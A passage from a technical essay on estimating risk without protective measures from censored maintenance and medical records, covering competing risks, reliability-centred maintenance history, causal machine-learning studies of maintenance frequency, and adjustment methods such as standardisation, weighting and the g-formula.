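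The policy based its decisions on 14 variables describing the patient's current condition. According to Murray and colleagues, the data did not include several factors that influence both treatment and survival, including antibiotics, bacterial cultures, control of the source of infection and other vasopressors. The policy also ignored recent trends, so two patients with the same blood pressure would look alike even if one was improving and the other getting worse.

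The reward function assigned −20 to a death and +1 to each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, so 20 reductions would cancel out a death before discounting. Murray and colleagues recommend a further analysis in which these smaller rewards can never outweigh the penalty for dying. A maintenance system that earned a small reward for every skipped inspection would have the same weakness.

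OVISS addressed hidden confounding by reporting an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the minimum strength of association that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away the whole result. The formula is E = R + √(R(R − 1)), where R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. The odds ratio of 0.81 therefore gives R = 1/√0.81 ≈ 1.11 and the reported E-value of 1.46. The weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27.

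A hidden factor would therefore not have to be very strong to account for the entire estimated benefit. Prompt antibiotics, for example, could do so if they were about one and a half times as common among patients treated as the policy recommends and improved survival by a similar factor. Murray and colleagues also find the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), although those trials did not test the timing that OVISS recommends.

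## What maintenance and failure records can and cannot show

The hospital database records whether a sepsis patient lived, whatever treatment the doctors chose, but maintenance records often lack an equivalent outcome. When a crew replaces a bearing after four years, the log shows four years of service without a failure, and nobody learns whether the bearing would have broken the next week or lasted another ten years. The more reliably crews replace parts before they fail, the fewer failures the log contains, and the less evidence it provides that the replacements were needed.

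Statisticians call such a record censored because it ends before the event of interest. Censoring does little harm when its cause is unrelated to the part's condition. For example, if a company closes a production line for commercial reasons and scraps its bearings, similar bearings elsewhere can be used to estimate fairly well how long the scrapped ones would have lasted. Early replacement causes more difficulty because crews usually have some idea of a part's condition and often replace it because they expect it to fail.

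### Two explanations for the same log

Let X be the age at which a part would fail if nobody replaced it early, and Z the age at which the crew would replace it if it had not failed yet. Failure and replacement are competing events, since whichever comes first prevents the other. The log records only the earlier age, T = min(X, Z), and which event occurred. The risk of failure by age t without early replacement is Pr(X ≤ t), which depends on X alone.

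Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, studied the same structure in laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that cause were the only one. The records do not determine how these times are distributed. Any model in which the times depend on one another has a counterpart in which they are independent, and both produce exactly the same records, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct. David Cox had reached the result earlier, and Heckman and Honoré (1989) name the theorem after both men.

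A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the choice of model. A plant's 1,000 pumps each start the year with a new seal, and 50 seals fail in the first six months. The crew then replaces 300 of the 950 surviving seals, and 65 of the other 650 fail before the year ends. The table covers only the original seals and gives two explanations for this log.

| | The crew ignores the seals' condition | The crew picks seals that are close to failure |
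|---|---|---|
| Failures in months 1–6 | 50 | 50 |
| Seals replaced at six months | 300 | 300 |
| Failures in months 7–12 among the other 650 | 65 | 65 |
| Replaced seals that would have failed in months 7–12 | 30 | 270 |
| Failures in the year without early replacement | 145 (14.5%) | 385 (38.5%) |

In the first model, the crew works through the pumps in numerical order, and 10% of the seals it removes would have failed, the same share as among the seals it leaves in place. In the second, the crew listens for leaks, and 90% of the seals it removes would have failed. A manager who stops the mid-year replacements can expect 30 extra failures a year in the first model and 270 in the second. The log contains only the first three rows, which can't show which figure is more likely.

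The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored records, assumes that X and Z are independent and gives 14.5%. A cruder model that counts every replaced seal as not having failed gives 11.5%, the lowest figure compatible with the log. The highest is 41.5%, which would be correct if all 300 replaced seals had been about to fail. Analysts can calculate this range without assuming anything about how the crew chose which seals to replace. Its width, 30 percentage points, is the share of seals that the crew replaced early, so when a plant protects more of its equipment, analysts learn less about the risk without protection.

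The better a crew is at replacing parts just before they fail, the more an analysis of the log can underestimate the risk of running parts without early replacement. Suppose a crew catches a share q of failing parts just before they fail, whatever their age. Let S(t) be the chance that a part would survive to age t without early replacement. The log shows only 1 − q of the failures at each age, so the failure rate among parts in service appears to be 1 − q times the true rate. An analyst who assumes that early replacement is independent of when a part would have failed then estimates survival as S(t)^(1 − q). If half the parts would fail within five years and the crew catches 90% of them, the estimated five-year risk is 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 6.7%. If the crew catches 99%, the estimate is 0.7%. A learned system that used these estimates to set replacement intervals would recommend lengthening them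 most at the plant whose crew catches the largest share of failing parts.

Wear is the confounder here, as in the compressor fleet. Recording it would help only if the crew had left some worn parts in service.

### What further assumptions can recover

Industrial databases have this structure too. Bedford and Cooke (2002), in *Reliability databases in perspective*, describe the raw data as histories of component sockets with competing risks. A socket is a position in the plant, such as the feed pump on a particular boiler, that successive components occupy. They consider the assumption of independent risks "frequently unwarranted" for such data. They also note that the categories for failures and maintenance actions are not fully standardised, which can cause confusion. For instance, if one plant logs the removal of a leaking seal as a failure and another logs it as preventive maintenance,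 the first will appear to have worse seals even if the seals are identical.

Cooke proposed an alternative to the independence assumption, called random signs censoring. It assumes that the crew's chance of catching a part in time does not depend on the age at which the part would have failed. The failures the crew misses are then a fair sample of all the failures that would have happened, so their ages give the distribution of X. In the example of the skilful crew, half of the missed failures would occur within five years, which gives the correct risk of 50% even though the crew prevents nine failures in ten. This calculation requires analysts to follow every part until it fails or the crew replaces it.

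If random signs censoring holds, parts must on the whole be younger when the crew replaces them than other parts are when they fail. A log with the opposite pattern rules the assumption out, but a log with the expected pattern does not prove it, because an independent model would fit equally well. The assumption also seems doubtful for equipment with two kinds of failure. Crews may catch slow wear in old parts but miss sudden cracks in young ones, and those early failures would then make parts look shorter-lived than they are.

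Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times under Preventive Maintenance*, examine a more detailed version, the repair alert model. If a part would fail at age x and the crew replaces it before then, the probability that they replace it by age z is G(z)/G(x), where the increasing function G describes how the crew's alertness changes with the part's age. If G(t) = t², half of these replacements happen in the last 29% of the time up to age x. If G(t) = t¹⁰, half happen in the last 7%, as one would expect from a crew that responds to late warning signs.

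The identity problem also arises between components. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004), in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks*, consider a system that stops when any one of its components fails. If engineers then renew the whole system, the records do not show when the other components would have failed, and analysts cannot estimate the components' separate lifetimes without an assumption they cannot test. Many real systems are not fully renewed after a failure, so the problem can take a different form in them.

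Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give conditions under which the negative result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds if the records include characteristics of the machines, such as load. The conditions apply to models in which load multiplies the failure rate and to models in which it speeds up or slows down ageing. Comparing machines under different loads then provides information that a single group of identical machines can't. But the answer depends on load acting as it does in the chosen family of models, and engineers have to justify that assumption on other grounds.

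Reliability engineers have tried to apply these ideas. *Assessing the impact of preventive maintenance based on censored data* (2004) surveys methods for removing the effect of censoring, which make different assumptions about how maintenance relates to failure. It describes them as at an early stage but already able to quantify the effect of some changes in maintenance strategy. *Failure and maintenance data extraction from power plant maintenance management databases* (2009) applies a competing-risk model to coal mills and reports that the model captures some features of the records. Where no assumption is credible, analysts can use ranges instead, like the one for the pump seals. *Analysis of Reliability Data Using Subsurvival Functions and Censoring Models* (2023) covers both approaches for data from an industrial reporting system.

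Scarcity of data is a separate problem, and solving it does not remove censoring. *Data-driven preventive maintenance for a heterogeneous machine portfolio* (2023) pools records from different types of machine when there are too few for each type, and uses statistical models to account for observable characteristics. The pooled estimate will still be biased if, for every type of machine, crews replace parts for reasons they do not record.

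Running parts until they break, as in the tests behind the Hitachi bearing data, prevents the problem from arising. Plants can let cheap parts fail in service if nothing serious follows, and laboratories can break some expensive ones, but airlines cannot do this with parts that an aircraft needs to stay in the air.

### Resnikoff's argument about critical failures

In 1978, the mathematician Howard Resnikoff turned this limit into a general argument in *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. Its stated purpose, as quoted in the forum post *Uncover the Mathematical Insight of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, was to describe mathematically a maintenance programme that United Air Lines had developed.

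A critical failure is one whose consequences are unacceptable to an organisation, such as the loss of an aircraft. To decide how much maintenance would prevent it, planners would most like to know how often and at what age it happens without that maintenance. They could learn this only by letting critical failures happen, and reliable statistics would require many of them. A maintenance programme that succeeds in preventing these failures therefore produces almost no such data. Resnikoff concluded that planners have to design maintenance for critical failures without the information they most need.

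The trade publication Reliabilityweb calls the practical result a "data dilemma". Owners can let low-cost failures happen and collect records until they can choose a maintenance policy with high confidence. But these failures matter little to the company, so getting the policy right has limited value.

Long periods without failure do not solve the problem, because however long they are, they are evidence only about the failure rate under existing maintenance. If a fleet runs for n hours without a critical failure, and the failure rate is constant, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/n. Three million hours without a critical failure would support a claim of less than one such failure per million hours under that maintenance.

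Resnikoff's argument is weaker against other kinds of evidence. Reliability databases often grade failures as critical, degraded or incipient, and the milder grades are usually far more common. Crews can also examine the parts they remove. If the crew in the pump example tested its 300 old seals on a bench and found that 30 leaked within the equivalent of six months' running, the first explanation would be much more plausible than the second. A test bench does not reproduce plant conditions exactly, but even a rough test could distinguish 30 leaking seals from 270. For a cracked or corroded part, engineers would need a physical model to estimate how much longer it would have lasted, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on the model.

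The argument also does not justify every existing protective measure. If critical failures are too rare to count, statistics cannot show that an overhaul prevents them either. United's engineers found good reasons to abandon most of their overhauls of this kind.

### How airlines justified fewer overhauls

For decades, airlines took components apart and rebuilt them after a fixed number of flying hours, because they believed every item had an age beyond which it was no longer safe. *Reliability-centered maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) describes the method that replaced this practice at United Airlines. Planners ask how each item can fail, classify the failures by the severity of their consequences, and schedule a task only if they can state a reason for it. The method cut the number of items scheduled for overhaul from 339 in the first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 to seven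 in the programme for the later DC-10.

The consequences of a failure determine what kind of argument can justify relaxing a safety measure. According to the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), the method puts safety and security first, at any cost, and uses cost-effectiveness as the criterion only after that. A pump may also need different maintenance in different places. Reliabilityweb's *Maintenance management* gives the example of a pump moved to a tank with a higher outflow rate, where the maintenance programme has to change because the pump has to deliver more. A model trained on records from the pump's first position would have no basis for recommending that change.

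The airlines' statistical evidence came from plotting failure rates against age. If a component is no more likely to fail in its next hour at 2,000 hours than at 200, rebuilding it at 2,000 hours cannot lower the failure rate, and a mistake during reassembly may raise it. Nowlan and Heap reported that 89% of the items analysed had no age at which wear-out began. AVweb's column *The Savvy Aviator #47* reports that, in the airline data, scheduled overhaul had little effect on the reliability of a complex item unless one failure mode dominated, and that for many items no form of scheduled preventive maintenance was both technically and economically feasible. According to the column, airlines also found that scheduled overhauls of turbine engines brought no benefit, while maintaining the engines based on their condition gave longer life, lower costs and better reliability.

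Evidence had also come from changing the overhauls themselves. Nowlan and Heap recount that in the late 1950s the American aviation regulator grew frustrated because no feasible change in the content or frequency of overhauls would control the failure rate of certain unreliable engines. This is more informative than comparing well-maintained engines with poorly maintained ones, because people had changed the protective measure and observed what followed.

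*Sometimes less is better*, published by the lubrication engineers' society STLE, describes an earlier case involving military aircraft. During the Second World War, the British scientist C. H. Waddington studied squadrons of B-24 Liberator bombers. Only 20 of their 40 aircraft were ready to fly, and many of the rest were undergoing maintenance or waiting for it. Waddington's team plotted unscheduled repairs against flying time and found that repairs rose sharply after each scheduled 50-hour service, then declined until the next one. If the services had been preventing faults, repairs should have been rarest just after a service.

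Waddington's comparison avoids the main weakness of the compressor example at the start, where worn machines received more inspections. Mechanics serviced every bomber after 50 hours whatever its condition, and the team compared periods before and after service rather than good aircraft with bad ones. Some of the peak could still reflect successful detection, if mechanics found old faults during the service and logged the repairs afterwards. Lengthening the interval between services and counting all repairs over several months would separate this explanation from Waddington's.

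The airline analysis had a similar advantage because a fixed overhaul limit applied to every unit of a type. Engineers could compare young and old units without worrying that someone had chosen the best ones to run longer between overhauls. But the fixed limit also left no data on units beyond it, which is a failure of overlap. Nowlan and Heap's method addresses this with age exploration: engineers extend the interval, examine units that reach the new age, and use the findings to decide whether to extend it again. According to WBDG, this process addresses the difference between the expected and actual life of equipment. Each extension provides evidence about a slightly weaker protective measure before anyone relies on it widely.

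Condition-based removals can make any plot of failures against age misleading, because they take out defective parts before they fail. Suppose that, without inspections, a type of pump would fail at a rate of 2 per million hours when young and 20 when old. Inspectors catch none of the failures in young pumps, which give no warning, and 90% of those in old pumps. The log then shows 2 failures per million hours at both ages. An engineer could reasonably conclude that a scheduled overhaul would not reduce failures in service while inspections continue. But if the plant also dropped the inspections because the curve was flat, old pumps would fail at ten times the logged rate. Counting removals for detected defects as well as failures would reveal the rise with age.

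The airlines therefore removed mostly one kind of protection, fixed overhaul dates. Engines without them were still inspected, and Nowlan and Heap's programme could add a task wherever the consequences of a failure justified one. A learned system that finds few failures after long intervals and recommends longer ones has the correlation but lacks the engineering reasons and the stepwise trials. It would need both for each item separately.

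The findings also do not apply equally to all equipment. Mokashi (2002), in *Shipboard maintenance possible future trends*, mentions three analyses of failure patterns, by United Airlines in 1968, Bromberg in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982, and calls their conclusions indisputable while conceding that their results varied considerably. That seems too strong if a particular percentage from aircraft is to be applied to another industry. ReliaMag's *Rethinking Maintenance* objects to treating 89% as a general rule and defends fixed intervals for equipment such as jaw crushers, which break rock in mines, arguing that these intervals can be based on failure history, the physics of wear and the operating environment. Nowlan and Heap's method also keeps scheduled replacement for parts that wear out predictably, so its advocates and critics differ mainly over how common such parts are outside aviation.

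### A test on maintenance contracts

Airline engineers needed years of operation to learn what happened after each relaxation. In *Optimizing the preventive maintenance frequency with causal machine learning*, the journal version of the contract study described earlier, Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues (2023) ask whether a learned model could estimate such effects from existing records. The manufacturer that supplied the data must choose how many preventive visits each machine receives per running period, which is a fixed number of operating hours. Overhauls cost the most, followed by failures and then preventive visits. Overhauls in this study are unplanned replacements of large parts of the machine, so the manufacturer wants to avoid them, whereas airlines scheduled overhauls as protection.

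The paper lists four of its more than 4,000 contracts as examples. A new machine had 1.42 visits and 0.91 failures per period, a 12-year-old machine had 2.24 visits and 7.24 failures, and a 15-year-old one had 2.89 visits and 8.47 failures. A 16-year-old machine had the most visits, 4.02, but only 2.52 failures. The four machines are of different types, so they don't establish a pattern, but the first three show how more maintenance can appear to go with more failures. In slides about the work, Vanderschueren and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a schematic plot in which age produces the same reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, that wear produced in the compressor fleet.

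In the researchers' simulation, the number of failures for machine i at t visits per period was

fᵢ(t) = 9 σ(v·xᵢ − 0.1 σ(w·xᵢ) t + ε),

where xᵢ contains the recorded characteristics, v and w are random positive weights, ε is noise, and the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term sets how prone the machine is to failure, and the second sets how much each visit helps. Overhauls followed the same formula with 7 in place of 9. Because maintenance always lowers the number of failures in this formula, the simulation leaves out the possibility that servicing introduces faults, as Waddington suspected.

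The researchers then compared three ways of choosing the frequency. The first adjusted for selection with a pair of neural networks. One network generated the outcomes a machine might have had at other frequencies, and the other was trained to distinguish them from the real outcome. Training the two against each other made the generated outcomes more realistic. Another network learned from the real and generated outcomes together. The second way trained an ordinary neural network on the recorded outcomes alone. The third used the adjusted estimates but gave every machine the same frequency.

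| Approach | Policy error | Cost relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequency per machine, adjusted for selection | 2.40 | 1.07 |
| Separate frequency per machine, not adjusted | 4.36 | 1.11 |
| One frequency for all machines, adjusted for selection | 8.77 | 1.24 |

The policy error is the average squared difference between the recommended and the ideal number of visits. Its square root gives typical errors of about 1.5, 2.1 and 3.0 visits per period, on a scale from 0 to 20. The figures are averages over five simulation runs, and the unadjusted network varied more between runs than the adjusted one. The unadjusted network also predicted outcomes less accurately across the whole range of frequencies, with an error of 18.27 for failures against 14.16 for the adjusted network. Ignoring the differences between machines led to larger errors than ignoring selection.

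These results do not show that the unadjusted model recommended too little maintenance. Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a model that prescribes two visits too many has the same policy error as one that prescribes two too few. The paper plots the signed differences for one run, but its only comment is that large errors were more common without adjustment. The cost ratio cannot show the direction of the error either, because unnecessary visits and unexpected failures both raise costs.

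In the results above, the frequencies were the ones the company had actually used. A second experiment replaced them with simulated frequencies in order to control the strength of selection with a parameter λ. Each machine's frequency came from the distribution

tᵢ ~ 20 Beta(1 + λδᵢ/10, 1 + λδᵢ),

where δᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the machine's characteristics. With λ = 0, every frequency from 0 to 20 is equally likely for every machine, and the two individual approaches performed about equally well. As λ rose to 30, the adjusted method remained stable while the unadjusted network deteriorated.

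Vanderschueren and colleagues consider λ = 30 realistic because the overall spread of maintenance frequencies then resembles the company's. A similar spread does not show how strongly the company's decisions depended on each machine, which is what selection means here. Raising λ also reduces maintenance across the fleet. At λ = 0 every machine averages 10 visits per period, while at λ = 30 a machine with a score of 0.1 averages 4.9 visits and one with a score of 0.9 averages 2.3. The ordinary network therefore has few examples of high frequencies to learn from.

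The formula also assigns fewer visits to machines with higher scores. Both the scores and the failure formula use random positive weights, so machines with higher scores are also, on average, more likely to fail. The simulated company therefore tended to give less maintenance to its more failure-prone machines, whereas the company in the paper's own example gives older machines more maintenance because they fail more. In the simulated data, a comparison that ignored machine characteristics would exaggerate the benefit of maintenance and so discourage relaxing it.

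The experiment is still useful evidence that a flexible model can make worse maintenance decisions when past assignments were selective, even if its data include every characteristic that matters. According to the paper, adjustment may fail when such a characteristic is missing, for example if the company had maintained machines at some locations more often but had not recorded the locations. To test the danger of wrongly relaxing maintenance directly, researchers would have to simulate engineers who give failure-prone machines more visits, delete the information those engineers used, and report whether the resulting schedules contain too few visits.

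## Causal estimates when the reasons for protection were recorded

If the records contain every reason why people provided or withheld protection, an analyst can correct for those reasons and use the records to estimate the risk without protection. The contract study corrected for recorded machine characteristics in this way. But an analyst can estimate several different risks from the same records, and has to determine which one is relevant to the decision before choosing a method.

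### Which risk to estimate

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four risks that a model might predict when people can start treatment after the prediction. It illustrates these risks with data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives the ten-year figures for a 50-year-old whose blood is filtered by machine, and adds equivalent questions about a pump.

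| Risk within ten years | Estimate | Equivalent question for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with or without a transplant | 43% | Will it fail under the present overhaul practice? |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Will it fail or receive an overhaul? |
| Death before any transplant | 34% | Will it fail before the crew overhauls it? |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% | Would it fail if nobody overhauled it? |

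Only the last row estimates the risk without protection, which the 43% under current care understates by 16 to 19 points. The range comes from four estimation methods that adjusted for a few characteristics, such as age, other illnesses and blood calcium. The example is only an illustration, and if surgeons favoured healthier patients for reasons outside that list, the true risk without protection would be lower.

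Developers often don't say which choice they made. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of time to death among dialysis patients. For five models, developers stopped following patients at transplantation without discussing what this assumed. For three they counted deaths after transplantation, for three they excluded patients who received transplants, and for five they did not explain what they had done. Stopping at transplantation is the same method that gave 14.5% for the pump seals. It assumes that transplantation is unrelated to the patient's condition, just as the pump calculation assumed that early removal was unrelated to the seal's condition.

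### Choosing what to adjust for

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the compressor fleet, arrows run from wear to inspection, from wear to failure and from inspection to failure. Yang and Bequette (2022), in *Observational process data analytics using causal inference*, recommend such diagrams to process engineers, who already work with drawings of pipes and instruments. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one thing does not directly affect another, and people who know the plant can dispute that assumption.

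The analyst represents an intervention by deleting every arrow into the action. A manager who sets one inspection interval for the whole fleet no longer considers wear, so the arrow from wear to inspection disappears. Many authors write the resulting risk as Pr(Y = 1 | do(A = a)), which means the same as Pr(Y(a) = 1).

In the original diagram, inspection and failure are also associated through their common cause, wear (inspection ← wear → failure). Under Pearl's back-door rule, the analyst adjusts for a set of variables that blocks every path starting with an arrow into the action and includes nothing the action affects. Wear satisfies the rule here. If the engineers judged wear only by an oil test, adjusting for the test result would also work, because wear influenced their decision only through that result.

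The rule against adjusting for consequences of the action is easy to break, because those consequences often predict the outcome very well. In a hypothetical plant with 2,000 machines, a random half receive a service, so there is no confounding. Before the service, each group of 1,000 has 100 machines with cracked shafts (which fail at a rate of 30%), 300 misaligned machines (10%) and 600 sound ones (1%). Cracks and misalignment both cause strong vibration. The service corrects misalignment but not cracks.

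| | Serviced | Not serviced |
|---|---|---|
| Weak vibration afterwards | 9 of 900 fail (1%) | 6 of 600 fail (1%) |
| Strong vibration afterwards | 30 of 100 fail (30%) | 60 of 400 fail (15%) |
| All machines | 39 of 1,000 fail (3.9%) | 66 of 1,000 fail (6.6%) |

The service prevents 27 failures, but it appears to have no effect among machines with weak vibration and to double the failure rate among those with strong vibration. It works by reducing vibration, so comparing machines with equal vibration hides that benefit. The serviced machines that still vibrate strongly are also the cracked ones, while most of the unserviced machines that vibrate strongly are only misaligned. An analyst who adjusted for vibration measured after the service would estimate failure rates of 8.25% with the service and 4.5% without it, and might advise the plant to stop servicing its machines.

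Vibration measured before the service is a different variable from vibration measured after it. If engineers had used the earlier reading to choose which machines to service, the analyst would have to adjust for it. A database that keeps only the latest reading mixes the two, so the analyst needs to know when each reading was taken as well as its value. *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) makes the general point that prediction and causal inference call for different ways of choosing variables. A procedure that chose variables for their predictive accuracy would probably choose vibration after the service.

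### Three ways to calculate the adjusted risk

Standardisation takes the failure rate under action a within each level of L and averages these rates over the whole population:

Pr(Y(a) = 1) = Σₗ Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) Pr(L = l).

With wear recorded, the compressors fall into two levels, 80% sound and 20% worn. Weighting the rate at each level by its share of the whole fleet gives the correct figures, which are 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6% for monthly inspection and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% for weekly inspection. Using the shares among machines inspected monthly would give too low a figure for monthly inspection, because 97% of those machines are sound.

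If L contains many columns, most combinations of values occur only once or not at all, so the analyst needs a model of the outcome given A and L. The analyst uses the model to predict each machine's risk with the interval set to weekly and again with it set to monthly, then averages each set of predictions over the fleet. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) lists g-computation as one name for this approach and warns that comparing a model's predictions with and without treatment is valid only when causal inference supports the comparison.

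Inverse-probability weighting uses a model of the historical policy instead of a model of failure. As with the mild and severe cases in the sepsis example, each machine that received action a has a weight of one divided by its probability of receiving a:

Pr(Y(a) = 1) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ = a) Yᵢ / Pr(A = a | Lᵢ),

where 1(Aᵢ = a) equals 1 if machine i received action a and 0 otherwise.

| | Units | Chance of this interval | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
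|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, monthly | 720 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Worn, monthly | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sound, weekly | 80 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Worn, weekly | 180 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 18 | 20 |

The weighted failures add up to 76 under monthly inspection and 28 under weekly inspection. Dividing by 1,000 again gives 7.6% and 2.8%.

Standardisation goes wrong if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting goes wrong if the model of the historical policy is. A doubly robust estimate combines them and needs only one of the two to be correct:

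Pr(Y(a) = 1) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [ m(Lᵢ) + 1(Aᵢ = a)(Yᵢ − m(Lᵢ)) / p(Lᵢ) ].

m(L) is the predicted risk under action a, and p(L) is the estimated probability of receiving a. The first term is the standardised estimate, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors.

Suppose the outcome model ignores wear and predicts a 2% risk for every unit on monthly inspection. Its predictions for the sound units are right on average, but the 20 worn units have 5.6 more failures than predicted. With a weight of 10, these count as 56 extra failures per 1,000 units, or 5.6%, which raises the estimate from 2% to 7.6%. If the outcome model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is again 7.6%. If both models ignore wear, the estimate is the misleading 2.8% in the raw records. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments,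 Evaluation, and Fairness*, prefer doubly robust estimates because in practice nobody knows whether either model is correct. Doubly robust estimates do not correct for a confounder that both models omit.

Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. With one month of compressor data, the standardised difference between the intervals is 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, compared with 1.7 for the uncorrected difference. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 worn units on monthly inspection, which account for 60 of the 76 weighted failures.

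### Industrial uses

Yang and Bequette analysed two years of records from a Cleveland-Cliffs steel plant, where solids sometimes settle in the channel that carries liquid steel and clog it. Operators had labelled each sample as normal or faulty, and the data had 37 inputs, including the steel's composition and temperature. Machine-learning models predicted clogging with promising accuracy, but the changes they suggested contradicted what engineers knew about the process.

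One contradiction concerned scrap, the recycled steel that plants use as a raw material and a coolant. Clogging was rarer when operators had added more scrap, although scrap makes steel less clean and should make clogging more likely. The recipe's temperature target explained the conflict. When the target was higher, operators added less scrap and more aluminium, which releases heat as it oxidises. Aluminium oxide is a main component of the clogs. The target was missing from the data, but it affected clogging only through scrap and aluminium, so adjusting for aluminium was enough to remove the confounding.

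In a logistic regression on scrap alone, the coefficient for scrap was −0.035 (p = 0.047). When aluminium was added to the regression, the coefficient became +0.075 (p = 0.038). The estimated effect of an extra unit of scrap therefore changed from a 3.4% decrease in the odds of clogging to a 7.8% increase.

This is a rare case of such a reversal in real plant records, though it concerns an ingredient and not a decision to relax protection. The evidence that the new sign is correct is limited. The paper compares it with the engineers' understanding of the process, which was also the basis for the diagram, and reports no trial in which the plant varied the amount of scrap. The diagram has no arrow from scrap to aluminium. If operators sometimes added aluminium to replace heat that the scrap had absorbed, the amount of aluminium would depend partly on the scrap, and adjusting for it would distort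 the estimate.

Yang and Bequette checked their method in a simulated chemical reactor, where a simulated operator lowered the feed rate whenever the raw material was more concentrated. The aim was to find out which of the two variables the plant should hold constant to make the product more consistent. Standard sensitivity analysis of 2,000 records attributed about 88% of the variance to concentration, which suggested holding concentration constant. The causal calculation predicted a larger reduction in variance from holding the feed rate constant (0.034) than from holding concentration constant (0.024). When the researchers simulated both changes, the variance was 0.0254 with a constant feed rate and 0.0354 with a constant concentration, so the causal ranking was right. However, they had given the method the true causal diagram, and a real plant cannot be sure that its diagram is correct.

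*Causal Inference–Based Study of Key Contributors to Industrial Accidents* (2023) applied regression, weighting and matching, which pairs similar cases, to reports of hazardous-material accidents from 1979 to 2019 in the Major Accident Reporting System, a European database. The study used standardised differences in means to check whether the groups it compared had similar recorded characteristics. Explosions and contractor involvement had an important influence on human casualties, and major releases had an important influence on environmental damage. Faults in plant and equipment seemed to matter more for environmental and material damage than for casualties.

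These results concern how bad an accident becomes once it happens. They cannot show whether a protective measure prevents accidents, because the database leaves out days when nothing went wrong. This omission could even make a good measure look harmful. Suppose two groups of sites each have 100 small leaks and 10 large ones, and gas detectors at one group stop 90 of the small leaks from becoming reportable accidents. Large leaks would then make up half of that group's reports, compared with 9% at the sites without detectors.

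### When protection changes the next decision

An overhaul changes a machine's condition, and engineers consider that condition when deciding how often to inspect the machine afterwards. The machine's condition is therefore both an effect of the overhaul and a confounder when estimating the effect of the inspections. Researchers call this treatment-confounder feedback.

Adding one earlier decision to the compressor example is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the company has 2,000 compressors and overhauls a randomly chosen half of them in spring. By summer, 20% of the overhauled units are worn, the same share as in the original fleet, compared with 50% of the others. The engineers then assign inspection intervals by wear as before, and failures depend only on wear and the interval.

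| | Recorded failure rate | Failure rate if the whole fleet followed this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul, weekly inspection | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Overhaul, monthly inspection | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| No overhaul, weekly inspection | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| No overhaul, monthly inspection | 4.8% | 16.0% |

An ordinary regression of failure on both measures gives misleading results whether or not it includes wear. If the analyst leaves wear out, monthly inspection looks safer than weekly inspection, for the same reason as before. If the analyst includes wear, the estimates for inspection are right but the overhaul appears useless, because a worn unit on monthly inspection has a 30% risk whether or not it had an overhaul. The overhaul helped by reducing the number of units that became worn. A company that cancelled overhauls on this evidence and inspected monthly would see its failure rate rise from 7.6% to 16%.

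The g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986, follows the order of events. For two decisions it is

Pr(Y(a₁, a₂) = 1) = Σₗ Pr(Y = 1 | a₁, l, a₂) Pr(L = l | a₁).

The g-formula differs from standardisation in its last term, which uses the amount of wear in machines with the same earlier treatment rather than in the whole fleet. Without an overhaul and with monthly inspection, the result is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. For longer sequences of actions, the analyst models how a machine's condition changes after each action, simulates many machines under the proposed plan and averages their outcomes. Small errors in the model of one step can accumulate over later steps.

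A marginal structural model gives the same answer by weighting. Each machine's weight is one divided by the product of the probabilities of the actions it received, given its history at each point. A sound machine that had monthly inspections and no overhaul has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.9) = 2.22, and a worn one has 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. The 450 sound machines had nine failures and the 50 worn ones had 15, so the weighted total is 320 failures among 2,000 machines, or 16%. In the weighted data, wear no longer influences which inspection interval a machine receives. The analyst can therefore regress failure on the two actions without including wear, so the estimate still includes the benefit of the overhaul.

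Doubly robust estimates exist for sequences too. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give a version that works backwards from the last decision:

V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γ V_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

V̂ is a model's estimate of the total future reward from state sₜ under the new policy, and Q̂ is the same estimate given the action aₜ. The reward at that step is rₜ, its importance-weighting ratio is ρₜ, and γ discounts later rewards. As in the single-decision formula, the weighted term corrects the model's error, but it also brings back the instability of importance weighting over long sequences.

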